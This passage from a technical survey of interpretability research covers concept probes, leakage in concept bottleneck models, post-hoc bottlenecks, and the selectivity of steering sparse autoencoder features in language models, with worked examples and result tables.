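However, a failed probe doesn't prove that the concept is absent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that low accuracy can also mean that the probe is too simple. The researcher may also have probed the wrong layer. Koh and colleagues' x-ray test was fairly thorough about layers, because they probed the output of every main block of the network and reported the best result. A correlation of 0.72 suggests that the network had learned a good deal about the concepts, or about something related to them.

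The bird test is less convincing, because they probed only one layer and used the species labels. The standard network identified the correct species for 82.5 percent of birds. For those birds, looking up the predicted species in a table of labels would give every concept correctly. This lookup would have a higher overall error than the probe only if the other 17.5 percent of predictions named species that differ from the right ones in more than half of their labels. This is unlikely, since most labels are negative and confused species tend to look alike. The network's species predictions therefore probably contained more information about the concept labels than the linear probe extracted. But this is again information about typical members of a species, and doesn't show that the network represents the wing colour of the bird in the photograph.

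The opposite error, where a probe finds a concept that the network doesn't use, may be more misleading. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) shows that a probe can indicate that a concept is present when the activations contain only a correlated feature. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, demonstrated the problem on a skin cancer classifier. They tested whether it relied on the outline of a microscope lens, which appeared in none of its training images. They added the outline to a growing share of the melanomas in the test images. As the outline became more correlated with melanoma, the importance that a linear probe assigned to it rose to as much as 12 percent of the total for all concepts, although the classifier had not changed.

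Their own method, ICON, divides the variation in a layer's activations among all the concepts and the answer, taking into account the correlations between them. It assigned the lens less than 1 percent of the variation in the last two layers. "Not learned" was the correct result, which is reassuring for anyone who wants to use the classifier. The result depends on the layer, because early layers still encoded the lens as a visible part of the image and later ones filtered it out.

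ICON also measures the share of variation that none of the concepts explain. A large share may mean that the list is missing a concept the network uses, or that the network encodes a listed concept nonlinearly. A bottleneck can't show this about an existing network, because training forces the new model to use the list.

Koh and colleagues' other objection to post-hoc analysis is that even a probe that predicts a concept accurately doesn't show how to change the activation so that only this concept changes. This objection is harder to answer, and Erogullari and colleagues' removal of the timestamp answers it only partly.

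## Leakage, missing concepts and bottlenecks added after training

A concept bottleneck model can predict every concept correctly and still not show how it reaches its answer. This happens when a concept score carries information about the answer that is not part of the concept, a problem called leakage.

Suppose half the knees in a dataset are healthy, a quarter have moderate arthritis and a quarter have severe arthritis. All the arthritic knees have bone spurs, and none of the healthy ones do.

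| Grade (invented numbers) | Share of knees | Bone spurs | Predicted score | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 50% | No | 0.1 | 0 |
| Moderate | 25% | Yes | 0.7 | 1 |
| Severe | 25% | Yes | 0.9 | 1 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the score detects bone spurs perfectly. But its exact value also encodes the grade, with 0.7 for moderate and 0.9 for severe, so an answer predictor with a second cutoff at 0.8 grades every knee correctly. If a radiologist corrects the score to 1 wherever there are bone spurs, this difference disappears. The model then grades every moderate knee as severe, and its accuracy falls from 100 to 75 percent even though every correction was right.

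Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define leakage using mutual information. The mutual information I(a; b) is the number of bits that a reveals about b, and the entropy H(b) is the number of bits needed to specify b completely. For a concept c, its score ĉ and the answer y, the concepts-task leakage is

CTL = max(0, [I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)] / H(y)).

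In the example, the grade has an entropy of 1.5 bits. The true concept gives 1 bit of information about the grade and the score gives all 1.5, so CTL is (1.5 − 1)/1.5, or 0.33. A second measure, interconcept leakage, compares the information two scores share with the information the two true concepts share.

### The first evidence

The one-concept x-ray models from the previous section show how large the effect can be. A predictor that received the true value of one concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. Jointly trained models with only that concept in the bottleneck had errors between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 of a joint model with all ten concepts. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* also used saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a score. The maps for "leg color" missed the bird's leg, and those for "wing pattern" covered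 the whole bird. The maps are weaker evidence than the errors because saliency methods may not suit concept scores.

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) found leakage even when the concept predictor was trained separately, without the answers, which had seemed to solve the problem. They used images of handwritten digits without any 4s or 5s, and trained a network on the two concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true value of both concepts was always "no", so neither could help to tell odd digits from even ones. A second network that received only the two predicted probabilities still correctly classified 69 percent of test images as odd or even, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

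The probabilities carry this information because they depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between 4s (or 5s) and other digits. The score for "is a 4" correlated at −0.72 with the first principal component of the images, and that component alone predicted odd or even with 86 percent accuracy.

Mahinpei and colleagues also tested what happens when a concept is missing. Their model had to predict whether at least two of three independently generated numbers were positive, but it was given concept labels for the signs of only two. The table shows the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

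| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Network given the two true signs | 0.875 |
| Joint bottleneck with two concept scores | 0.999 |

When the two known signs differ, the answer depends entirely on the third number, so no predictor that uses only the true signs can exceed 0.875. The joint model did better because its two scores also contained information about the third sign. A classifier could predict that sign from either score with an AUC of about 0.75.

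Adding an unlabelled third score for the missing concept did not solve the problem. This score did not reliably represent the third sign, and it sometimes carried information about the other two. Removing correlations between scores was not enough either, because uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, x and x² are uncorrelated, but x determines x².

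### Measuring leakage and finding its causes

Leakage can be present even when ordinary accuracy scores show no sign of it. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on images of simple three-dimensional scenes and gave the second weaker concept supervision. Both predicted all the concepts and answers perfectly. After the researchers corrected every concept, the first model was as accurate as a predictor trained on the true concepts, but the second was 67 percentage points less accurate. The second model also had clearly higher leakage scores.

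The correlation between CTL and this loss of accuracy ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight datasets. An older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, was less reliable: its correlation was −0.06 on a set of skin images, and it indicated leakage in models that cannot leak.

Corrections alone can miss leakage. In the knee example, a predictor trained on the true concept would also be right for only 75 percent of the knees, so comparing it with the corrected model would reveal no leakage, although CTL is 0.33. But mutual information is hard to estimate, especially when a model represents each concept by a vector. In *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025) proposed a related measure and found that its stability depends on the classifier used to estimate it. They tested it mainly on synthetic data.

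Parisini and colleagues identified four causes of leakage:

- **Weak concept supervision.** In joint training, this means a small λ.
- **Scores with too much room.** For yes-or-no concepts, unbounded scores leaked more than probabilities did.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing concepts increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.
- **An answer predictor that is too simple.** This increased leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. If the answer is whether exactly one of two signs is present, for example, a linear predictor cannot compute it from the true values, so training favours hiding the answer in the scores.

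Raising λ reduced leakage but did not eliminate it, and very high values sometimes kept the model from learning the task.

### Why ordinary training leaves the bottleneck open

In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the usual training objective rewards each score for containing its concept but does not require it to exclude other information. In the knee example, the concept loss would push both 0.7 and 0.9 towards 1, but scores of 0.98 and 0.99 would have almost no concept loss and would still distinguish moderate from severe cases.

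Almudévar and colleagues therefore add noise to each score during training and penalise its distance from a fixed target, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. This is the β-VAE's KL penalty with a prior whose mean depends on the concept instead of being 0 for every latent. The penalty discourages small differences in score between knees with bone spurs, and the noise makes any that remain hard to read.

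One test of the method used Shapes3D, with the object's shape as the answer and its colour and size as the concepts. After accounting for the concepts, an ordinary bottleneck's scores still removed 18 percent of the uncertainty about the floor and wall colours and 21 percent of the uncertainty about orientation, which was irrelevant to the answer. With a strong penalty, both figures fell to zero. The penalty had a smaller effect on the bird photographs, where the measure fell from 3.8 to 2.4 percent.

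The table shows the accuracy of the answers. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs in ten classes, and AwA2 is a set of animal photographs.

| Dataset | No concepts | Ordinary bottleneck | Weak penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 100% | 100% | 100% | 32.2% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 72.1% | 73.8% | 72.4% | 70.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 77.4% | 77.6% | 78.3% | 77.4% | 73.5% |
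| AwA2 | 91.6% | 91.1% | 90.6% | 90.1% | 88.7% |

An object's colour and size are of little use for predicting its shape, so the ordinary bottleneck's perfect accuracy on Shapes3D must have come from leakage. Almudévar and colleagues reasonably treat the drop to 30 percent as a sign that the remedy works. On the bird data, the strong penalty lowered task accuracy by about 4 percentage points, while concept accuracy hardly changed (96.3 to 95.8 percent).

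A simpler remedy is a hard bottleneck, which rounds each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to the answer predictor. In the knee example, 0.7 and 0.9 both become 1. Parisini and colleagues found no significant leakage in hard models whose answer predictors were trained on the true concepts. But hard bottlenecks often lose more accuracy. In Almudévar and colleagues' comparison, two hard designs that also model dependencies between concepts reached 68.9 and 62.3 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

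Rounding the scores does not make the concepts meaningful. Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of random yes-or-no concepts captured a surprising amount of information about the digit images. CTL would not detect this, because the true labels of those random concepts contain the same information.

### When the list of concepts is incomplete

A bottleneck without leakage can't be more accurate than its concepts allow. With only 22 of the 112 bird concepts, an independently trained model identified 47.6 percent of the birds correctly. Parisini and colleagues recommend checking in advance whether the concepts are sufficient for the task by training flexible classifiers on the true concepts. They advise against a concept-based model if these classifiers do badly and no more concept labels are available.

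*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that ruling out all leakage is too strict, because most real concept lists are incomplete. With an incomplete list, a model without leakage also gives only a partial explanation, and it makes more mistakes. The paper therefore proposes allowing "benign leakage", where the model keeps the information about the answer that the concepts lack, but the information about each concept stays in a known part of the representation that an intervention can change separately.

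The model in the main example uses 500 unlabelled numbers alongside the 22 concept scores. Its training includes an extra loss, the error of its answer when all 22 concepts are set to their true values. It identified 73.3 percent of the birds, and correcting its concepts raised its accuracy further. It predicted the concepts about as well as the independent model, with an AUC of 0.937 against 0.939. Without the extra loss, a model of the same design hardly responded to corrections.

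Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights that the two models use to predict each species. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, compared with 4.5 for two independent models with different seeds and 2.0 for the model without the extra loss. This shows that the two models use the concepts similarly, but it doesn't measure how much of a prediction the concepts explain. For example, five concepts that each contribute 1 would add 5 to a species' score, while 500 unlabelled numbers that each contribute 0.05 would add 25.

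Improved answers after concept corrections can also be misleading. Concept embedding models compute two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent", and correcting the concept selects one of them. Parisini and colleagues found that, on the birds dataset and one synthetic dataset, the vector that matched the truth carried more information about the answer than the other one. Selecting the correct vector can therefore improve the answer partly by giving the model information unrelated to the concept. They found no such effect on three other datasets.

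Whether benign leakage is acceptable depends on the purpose. A model with 500 extra numbers may be the better choice for someone who wants accurate predictions and the ability to correct them. But those numbers are a serious problem if a doctor has to justify a decision by the listed concepts alone.

### Adding a bottleneck to a finished network

All the models so far need concept labels during training. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, instead build a bottleneck on a network that someone has already trained:

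1. Collect images with and without each concept, 50 pairs in their experiments, and record the frozen network's activation h for each image. These images don't have to come from the network's training data.
2. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The direction perpendicular to its boundary is the concept vector v.
3. Project every activation onto each concept vector, which gives the concept score s = h·v / |v|².
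4. Train a sparse linear map from the scores to the answer, with a penalty that keeps most of its weights at or near zero.
5. If the result is not accurate enough, freeze everything and train a residual path, a second linear map from the whole activation to the answer. Its output is added to that of the first map.

For networks such as CLIP, which represent images and text in the same space, the first two steps need no images. The concept vector for "stripes" can be the text encoder's output for that word.

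In the running example, the concept vectors are striped (1, 0), red (−0.5, 0.866) and round (−0.5, −0.866). They have unit length, so each score is the dot product of the activation and the concept vector.

| Concepts on | Activation | Striped score | Red score | Round score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | (−0.5, 0.866) | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| striped and red | (0.5, 0.866) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
| all three | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

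The red score is 1 for an input that is only red but 0.5 for one that is both red and striped, because the vectors for the two concepts point partly in opposite directions. The red score therefore also contains information about other concepts. If the task is to find inputs that are red and have no other concept, the new answer predictor can use a cutoff of 0.75 on the red score alone. Correcting the red score of a striped red input from 0.5 to 1 would then produce the wrong answer. This is the same failure as in the knee example, but it is caused by overlapping directions instead of joint training.

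Yuksekgonul and colleagues used 170 concepts for the two CIFAR datasets, 112 for the bird images and 8 for the skin lesion images. CIFAR-100 has 100 classes. They used ISIC to test a skin lesion model on images from a different source.

| Dataset and measure | Original network | Post-hoc bottleneck | With residual path |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, accuracy | 88.8% | 77.7% | 87.1% |
| CIFAR-100, accuracy | 70.1% | 52.0% | 68.0% |
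| Birds, accuracy | 61.2% | 58.8% | 61.0% |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000), AUC | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Skin lesions (ISIC), AUC | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

The bottleneck did well on the birds and on HAM10000, where eight concepts were almost enough. The largest weights for malignant lesions went to signs that dermatologists also use, such as blue-whitish veils. On the other datasets, the paper's claim that a conversion need not sacrifice performance depends mostly on the residual path. The paper also describes the ISIC result without that path as matching the original network, which is hard to reconcile with a drop from 0.821 to 0.736.

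### Accuracy with meaningless concepts

Good accuracy does not require meaningful concept vectors, which makes it less reassuring. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, replaced the concept vectors with random directions and trained the answer predictor as usual. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose with the number of random directions, and bottlenecks with real concepts were only slightly more accurate than random ones of the same size.

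Random directions work because they can preserve the activation. In the running example, the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) correspond to no concept. The striped red activation (0.5, 0.866) scores 0.99 and 0.12 on them, and multiplying each score by its direction and adding the results recovers the activation. An answer predictor can therefore do anything with these two scores that it could do with the original activation. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove that exact recovery is possible in general if the activations lie in a flat subspace with no more dimensions than there are random directions.

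Some of the gain that Yuksekgonul and colleagues report on CIFAR-100 may therefore come from having more directions. Their accuracy rose from 52 to 60 percent when they took the concepts from CLIP's text encoder, but the number of concepts also rose, from 170 to 527.

Schmalwasser and colleagues then tested the concepts directly on synthetic images of single objects, such as a red striped square. A known rule assigned each image to one of 36 classes based on its concepts. They applied this rule to the predicted concepts and compared the result with that of a trained answer predictor.

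| Source of the concept vectors | Concept accuracy | Trained answer predictor | Known rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images from the task, true labels | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visually different images, true labels | 77% | 100% | 21% |
| Images from the task, labels with 25% random errors | 98% | 100% | 98% |
| Images from the task, labels from CLIP | 56% | 99% | 54% |
| Images from the task, labels from Grounding DINO | 85% | 100% | 4% |

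Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a text description, often failed to detect the concepts in these artificial images. Its 85 percent accuracy is probably misleading, because most concepts are absent from any one image and a labeller that usually marks concepts absent will usually be right. Accuracy under the known rule was barely above the 3 percent expected from guessing, but the trained predictor's accuracy gave no sign of this.

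Random labelling errors did little damage because they average out, but systematic errors are worse. If a labelling model reports a boat whenever it detects water, the learned "boat" direction will partly represent water. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that label errors uncorrelated with the network's activations are harmless for a standard class of linear models.

For concept vectors from other images, they propose a check that needs no concept labels for the task. They train a classifier to distinguish activations of the concept images from activations of the task images. The more easily the classifier separated the two, the worse the concepts transferred, with a correlation above 0.9. The check is easy to run and gives a useful warning, but they demonstrated the correlation only on the synthetic images.

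*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, published in November 2026, uses a different check by retraining the model with shuffled concept labels. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. A hard bottleneck passed this test on both CIFAR datasets. A label-free bottleneck, a common type that gets its concept labels from CLIP, remained almost as accurate as before. Giving the label-free model the true concepts sharply lowered its accuracy.

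### Explaining the old network or replacing it

A post-hoc bottleneck keeps the original network up to the chosen layer and replaces everything after it with a new map from concepts to answers. This map is trained on the correct labels, not the original network's predictions, so its weights show how the concepts can predict the answer, which may differ from how the original network used them.

The accuracy figures give a minimum for how often the original network and the bottleneck disagree. On CIFAR-100, the original network was right on 70.1 percent of images and the bottleneck on 52.0 percent, so they gave different answers on at least 18.1 percent. The minimum for the bird images is only 2.4 percent, but the true figure could be much higher, since two models can be equally accurate and make different mistakes. Even perfect agreement would not show that both use the same concepts, because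 random directions can also reproduce the original network's answers.

The concept weights therefore describe a real step in the new model's computation, but they are much weaker evidence about the old network.

### What the residual path does to the explanation

The residual path brings accuracy closer to the original network's but makes the concept weights harder to interpret. The concept scores and the residual path are both linear in h, so together they form a linear classifier on h. For any choice of concept weights, some residual path makes the whole system identical to the original network's linear output layer.

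Suppose the old network's output for "striped" is the first number of h, and the bottleneck has only one concept, "round". The table shows three ways to divide the output for an input that is only striped.

| Weight on round | Contribution of round | Contribution of residual path | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 1 |

With a suitable residual path, all three systems give the same output for every input, but their explanations conflict. Being round counts against being striped in the first system and in favour of it in the last. Yuksekgonul and colleagues avoid this ambiguity by fitting the concept weights first, then fitting the residual path only to the remaining errors. This convention is sensible, but it credits each concept with anything correlated with it. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025)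 describes a variant that passes the scores and the full activation together to one classifier, which removes this protection against ambiguity.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues report that their residual path mostly changed predictions that were wrong, but that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. They also tested how it affects editing. In each of ten experiments, one class always appeared with an irrelevant object in the training images, such as tables with dogs, but without it in the test images. They edited the model by setting the irrelevant concept's weight to zero and rescaling the other weights. Accuracy rose from 65.6 to 75.0 percent without the residual path, but only from 65.7 to 71.3 percent with it, probably because the residual path still carried information about the irrelevant object.

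The difference almost disappeared when 30 volunteers chose which concepts to remove. Their edits raised accuracy by 9.9 percentage points without the residual path and 9.4 with it. Editing can therefore still improve a model that has a residual path, but the model may keep using a concept after it has been removed from the visible part.

### Correcting concepts in the original network

Koh and colleagues objected that a probe can find a concept in a trained network without showing how to change that concept alone. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, offer a partial answer that keeps the network's later layers. They train a probe q on a small set of images with concept labels. To correct the concepts to c′, they look for a new activation h′ that minimises

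λ L(q(h′), c′) + d(h, h′).

The first term is small when the probe predicts the desired concepts from h′, and the second keeps h′ close to the original activation. The rest of the network then computes its output from h′.

In the running example, the probe for striped had w = (1, 0) and b = −0.25. The smallest change that makes the probe classify the striped red activation (0.5, 0.866) as not striped moves it to (0.25, 0.866), whereas an input that is only red has the activation (−0.5, 0.866). The edited activation matches none of the eight combinations in the original table, so the later layers may respond to it unpredictably. A larger λ can move the activation further, but there is little to gain from doing so once the probe's output is nearly certain.

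Laguna and colleagues measure a network's intervenability as the average reduction in its error when someone supplies concept values:

E[error before the edit − error after the edit].

If correcting the concepts does not reduce the error, the network may not use them, or the probe may have found the wrong direction. The researchers can fine-tune the network to increase its intervenability. In the simplest version, they change only the layers after the edited activation, so the probe remains valid. Fine-tuned chest x-ray classifiers responded better to corrections than concept bottleneck models.

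Only the version without fine-tuning is a post-hoc method in the sense used here. Fine-tuning trains the network to rely on the concepts, so a good response afterwards is weak evidence of how the original network worked.

### Bottlenecks built from sparse autoencoder features

Projection gave red a score of 0.5 because it ignored the overlap with striped, while the correct sparse code gives it 1. This is one reason to build a bottleneck from the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Another is that nobody has to list the concepts in advance. *Concepts from Representations*, described earlier, takes this approach. Because SAEs often lack the concepts users want, Kulkarni and colleagues add a bottleneck of user-chosen concepts to the SAE.

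These hybrids inherit problems from both methods. A different seed can produce a different list of concepts, and absorption can make corrections go wrong. For example, in the dictionary with a merged atom for "striped and red", a user might correct the striped feature of a striped red input from 0 to 1. The answer predictor was trained on codes in which the merged feature already represents both properties, so it would in effect count the stripes twice.

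The strength of an SAE feature can also leak information that its name doesn't cover. This is harder to notice in large dictionaries, because even random directions preserve most of an activation if there are enough of them. High accuracy therefore doesn't show that the features' names are correct.

Espinosa Zarlenga points out that the condition for benign leakage resembles a goal of SAE research, finding features that each respond to one concept. An SAE also has a counterpart to the residual path: the part of the activation it fails to reconstruct. Adding this error back after editing a feature preserves more of the network's behaviour, but the error may still contain the concept the edit was meant to remove.

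### Concept layers in language models

Incomplete concept lists are an especially difficult problem for language models because no practical list of concepts determines the next word of a text. Steerling-8B, which Madsen and colleagues trained with a concept layer, uses more than 33,000 concepts. Activations in models of this size usually have only a few thousand numbers, so the scores for all these concepts could in principle preserve an entire activation.

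Steerling-8B's good benchmark results therefore do not show that its scores measure the concepts named in their labels. Retraining a smaller model of the same design with shuffled concept labels would be a more direct test. If its predictions remained almost as good, they could not depend much on the meaning of the concepts.

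## Separate features and separate control of behaviour

Interpretability papers use "intervention" for changing a latent of a β-VAE, a score in a concept bottleneck or a feature of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), but these changes test different things.

### Three kinds of intervention

With a β-VAE, a researcher changes one latent, keeps the others fixed and decodes the result. The decoder has no other input, so the new image shows how it uses that latent. This can reveal a latent that mixes features. In Higgins and colleagues' model of celebrity photographs, for example, one latent changed age and gender together. The test gives no information about any network other than the β-VAE.

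In a concept bottleneck, the answer depends on the scores by design. In the knee example, anyone could have used the bone-spur score's weight to work out the effect of correcting the score. The edit shows how the score affects the answer, but not whether the score measures bone spurs.

Steering an SAE feature changes a network that nobody built around the SAE. The researcher encodes the activation h, changes one entry of the code from aᵢ to aᵢ′, decodes the new code and adds back the SAE's original reconstruction error. Everything except the edited feature cancels, which leaves

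h′ = h + (aᵢ′ − aᵢ) dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the feature's atom. The network's later layers then compute an output from h′. The SAE's weights do not determine this output, so steering is a real experiment on the network. If the output changes, the later layers respond to the direction dᵢ. They may still not use this direction for the concept in the feature's label, because h′ can be unlike any activation the network normally produces.

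### Matching claims to evidence

*Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts interpretability claims using Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions. From lowest to highest, the levels are association (whether A and B occur together), intervention (whether changing A changes B) and counterfactuals (whether B would have been different in a particular case if A had been different). Evidence for one level does not justify a claim at a higher level. The table applies this hierarchy to a language model that refuses harmful requests.

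| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The layer contains information about refusal | A probe predicts refusal from the activations on new prompts |
| Changing this direction changes how often the model refuses | Steering changes the refusal rate over a set of prompts |
| A different activation would have made the model refuse this prompt | The same prompt, run again with the changed activation |
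| The model needs this component in order to refuse | Removing the component prevents refusal |
| This direction is the model's refusal variable | Steering also works on new kinds of prompt, affects little else, and fits the rest of the model's computation |

The third claim is easier to test in neural networks than in medicine, where nobody can treat the same patient twice from the same starting point. The hard part is deciding which activation corresponds to "the same prompt, but without this concept".

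In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, about half could be read as stronger than their evidence. The figure depends on how one reads verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use without meaning anything causal.

### Sentences with four known concepts

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, tested whether good results at the associational level predict good results at the interventional one. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences with four labelled concepts:

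- voice: active or passive
- tense: present or past
- sentiment: positive, neutral or negative
- domain: news, science, fantasy or other

"The brilliant scientist celebrates the remarkable findings", for example, is in the active voice and present tense, positive, and about science. The researchers could set the correlation between two values, such as "positive" and "science", by making them occur together more often in the training data. The test sentences had no such correlations.

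They ran the sentences through two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and trained several kinds of SAE and linear probes on the activations. To compare them, they first used the mean correlation coefficient:

MCC = (1/n) Σⱼ ρ(fⱼ, zⱼ)

Here zⱼ is a yes-or-no label such as "past tense", fⱼ is the activity of the feature that correlates best with this label in the training data, and ρ is their correlation on the test sentences. A score of 1 means that every label has a feature that correlates perfectly with it on the test sentences.

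Two further scores show whether features mix concepts or concepts spread over several features. Let Rᵢⱼ be the importance of feature i to a classifier that predicts concept j, scaled so that the importances for each concept add up to 1. Let Pᵢⱼ be the share of feature i's total importance that belongs to concept j. The disentanglement of feature i and the completeness of concept j are then

Dᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ Pᵢⱼ log Pᵢⱼ and Cⱼ = 1 + Σᵢ Rᵢⱼ log Rᵢⱼ.

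The base of the logarithm is the number of concepts for disentanglement (D) and the number of features for completeness (C), so both scores run from 0 to 1. With four concepts, a feature that has 90 percent of its importance for tense and 10 percent for voice has a disentanglement of 0.77. A concept spread equally over 10 of 1,000 features has a completeness of 0.67.

The probes had clearly higher MCCs than the SAEs until the correlation between the two chosen values reached about 0.9, when the probes' scores fell sharply. All the SAEs had high disentanglement but low completeness, meaning that most features followed one concept but each concept was spread over many features. For most kinds of SAE, a classifier improved little after about ten features per concept.

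These results suggested that steering a feature might affect its own concept too little but should not affect other concepts. Mueller and colleagues predicted this before testing it.

### Steering one feature moves several concepts

For each concept value, they set the feature that correlated best with it to five times that feature's highest activity in the training data. They then used probes on the model's last layer to measure how the log-odds of every concept value changed. The log-odds are the probe's score before it is converted to a probability.

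Let Δᵢⱼ be the change in concept value j after steering the feature for i. The two scores are

independence of i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δⱼᵢ| and selectivity of i = |Δᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Δᵢⱼ|,

where the sums leave out all values of the concept to which i belongs. Independence is high if only its own feature moves a concept. Selectivity is high if a feature moves only its own concept. Neither score has an upper limit, and a score of 1 means that the intended effect is as large as all the unintended ones together. The table gives the average scores, with the best single score in brackets. SSAE stands for sparse shift autoencoder, a variant described below.

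| SAE type | Correlation in training | Pythia: independence | Pythia: selectivity | Gemma: independence | Gemma: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
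| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Steering usually moved the intended concept in the right direction, but it also moved others. For a feature with a selectivity of 0.29, the unintended effects add up to 3.4 times the intended one. These are spread over the seven to nine values of the other concepts, so the average side effect is about 40 to 50 percent as large as the intended effect. Some features did much better, so selective control is possible for some concepts. Stronger correlation in the training data did not consistently make the scores worse.

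The probes may account for some of the side effects. On ordinary sentences, each probe was accurate for its own concept and no better than chance for the others, but a probe's log-odds can shift without changing its classification. In the running example, for instance, adding the striped atom to a red activation gives exactly the activation of a striped red input, yet the red score falls from 1 to 0.5, as in the post-hoc bottleneck.

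The generated texts are more direct evidence, although there are only a few examples. When a science feature was steered, Gemma continued "Once upon a time" with a story about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. With an SAE trained on data where science and positive sentiment were completely correlated, Gemma also described the girl as "brave".

### Additive effects without selectivity

The side effects may occur because features interact in the later layers. To test this, Mueller and colleagues steered two features separately, added the changes in log-odds, and compared the sum with the change from steering both at once. The sums predicted the joint effects almost perfectly, with R² between 0.98 and 1.00.

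Additivity says nothing about how many concepts each feature affects. Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, gives an approximation for small changes that helps to explain this. Adding α times the atom d to the activation h changes the outputs by about

α J(h) d,

where the matrix J(h) contains the sensitivity of each output to each entry of h. For two atoms the change is α J(h)(d₁ + d₂), which is the sum of the separate changes whatever J(h) contains. For d₁ to be selective, J(h)d₁ must also be close to zero for every concept except one.

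In the running example, suppose that the later layers read each concept along its own direction.

| Feature increased by 1 | Striped reading | Red reading | Round reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | +1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Red | −0.5 | +1 | −0.5 |
| Both | +0.5 | +0.5 | −1 |

The third row is exactly the sum of the first two, but each feature changes all three readings. Its selectivity is 1/(0.5 + 0.5), or 1.

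For the SSAEs, additivity follows almost entirely from algebra, because they were trained on the last layer, the same layer the linear probes used. The ReLU and Top-K SAEs were trained on a middle layer, so their result shows that the network's layers between that layer and the last respond almost linearly to this kind of steering.

Additive side effects are predictable, so a researcher might be able to cancel some of them. Increasing striped by 1.33 and red by 0.67 raises the striped reading by 1 and leaves the red reading unchanged. The round reading still falls by 1, because the three readings in this plane always sum to zero. A layer with more dimensions than concepts would leave more room for such corrections.

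The effect of suppressing several features together is not always the sum of their separate effects. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, suppressed three features of the language model Qwen3-1.7B that were active in philosophical answers. Suppressing any one of them left recipes and repair instructions intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength made the model fill some of these texts with placeholder words. The joint change was almost twice as large as each single one, but size alone does not explain the damage. By a strict test, placeholder patterns appeared in 7 of 72 texts after joint suppression, compared with 6 of 2,400 after random changes that distorted the activations equally.

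### Features that detect and features that control

Mueller and colleagues chose the features that best detected each concept, but these may be the wrong ones to steer. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) gave each feature two scores. Both scores start from the 20 words or parts of words that the feature's atom would promote most if it acted directly on the model's output.

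- The **input score** is the share of the words that most strongly activate the feature that are also on this list.
- The **output score** measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the top-ranked word from the list after a neutral opening, "In my experience,".

Researchers scored 100 features from each layer of two Gemma-2 models. High input scores were common in the first half of the layers and high output scores in the last third, but few features had both. A feature in layer 8 for the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Strong steering with this feature made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A "hair" feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and moderate steering with it produced a coherent sentence about a girl's hair.

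The difference makes sense for a model that predicts the next word, because its early layers have to represent the word just read and its late layers have to predict the one that follows.

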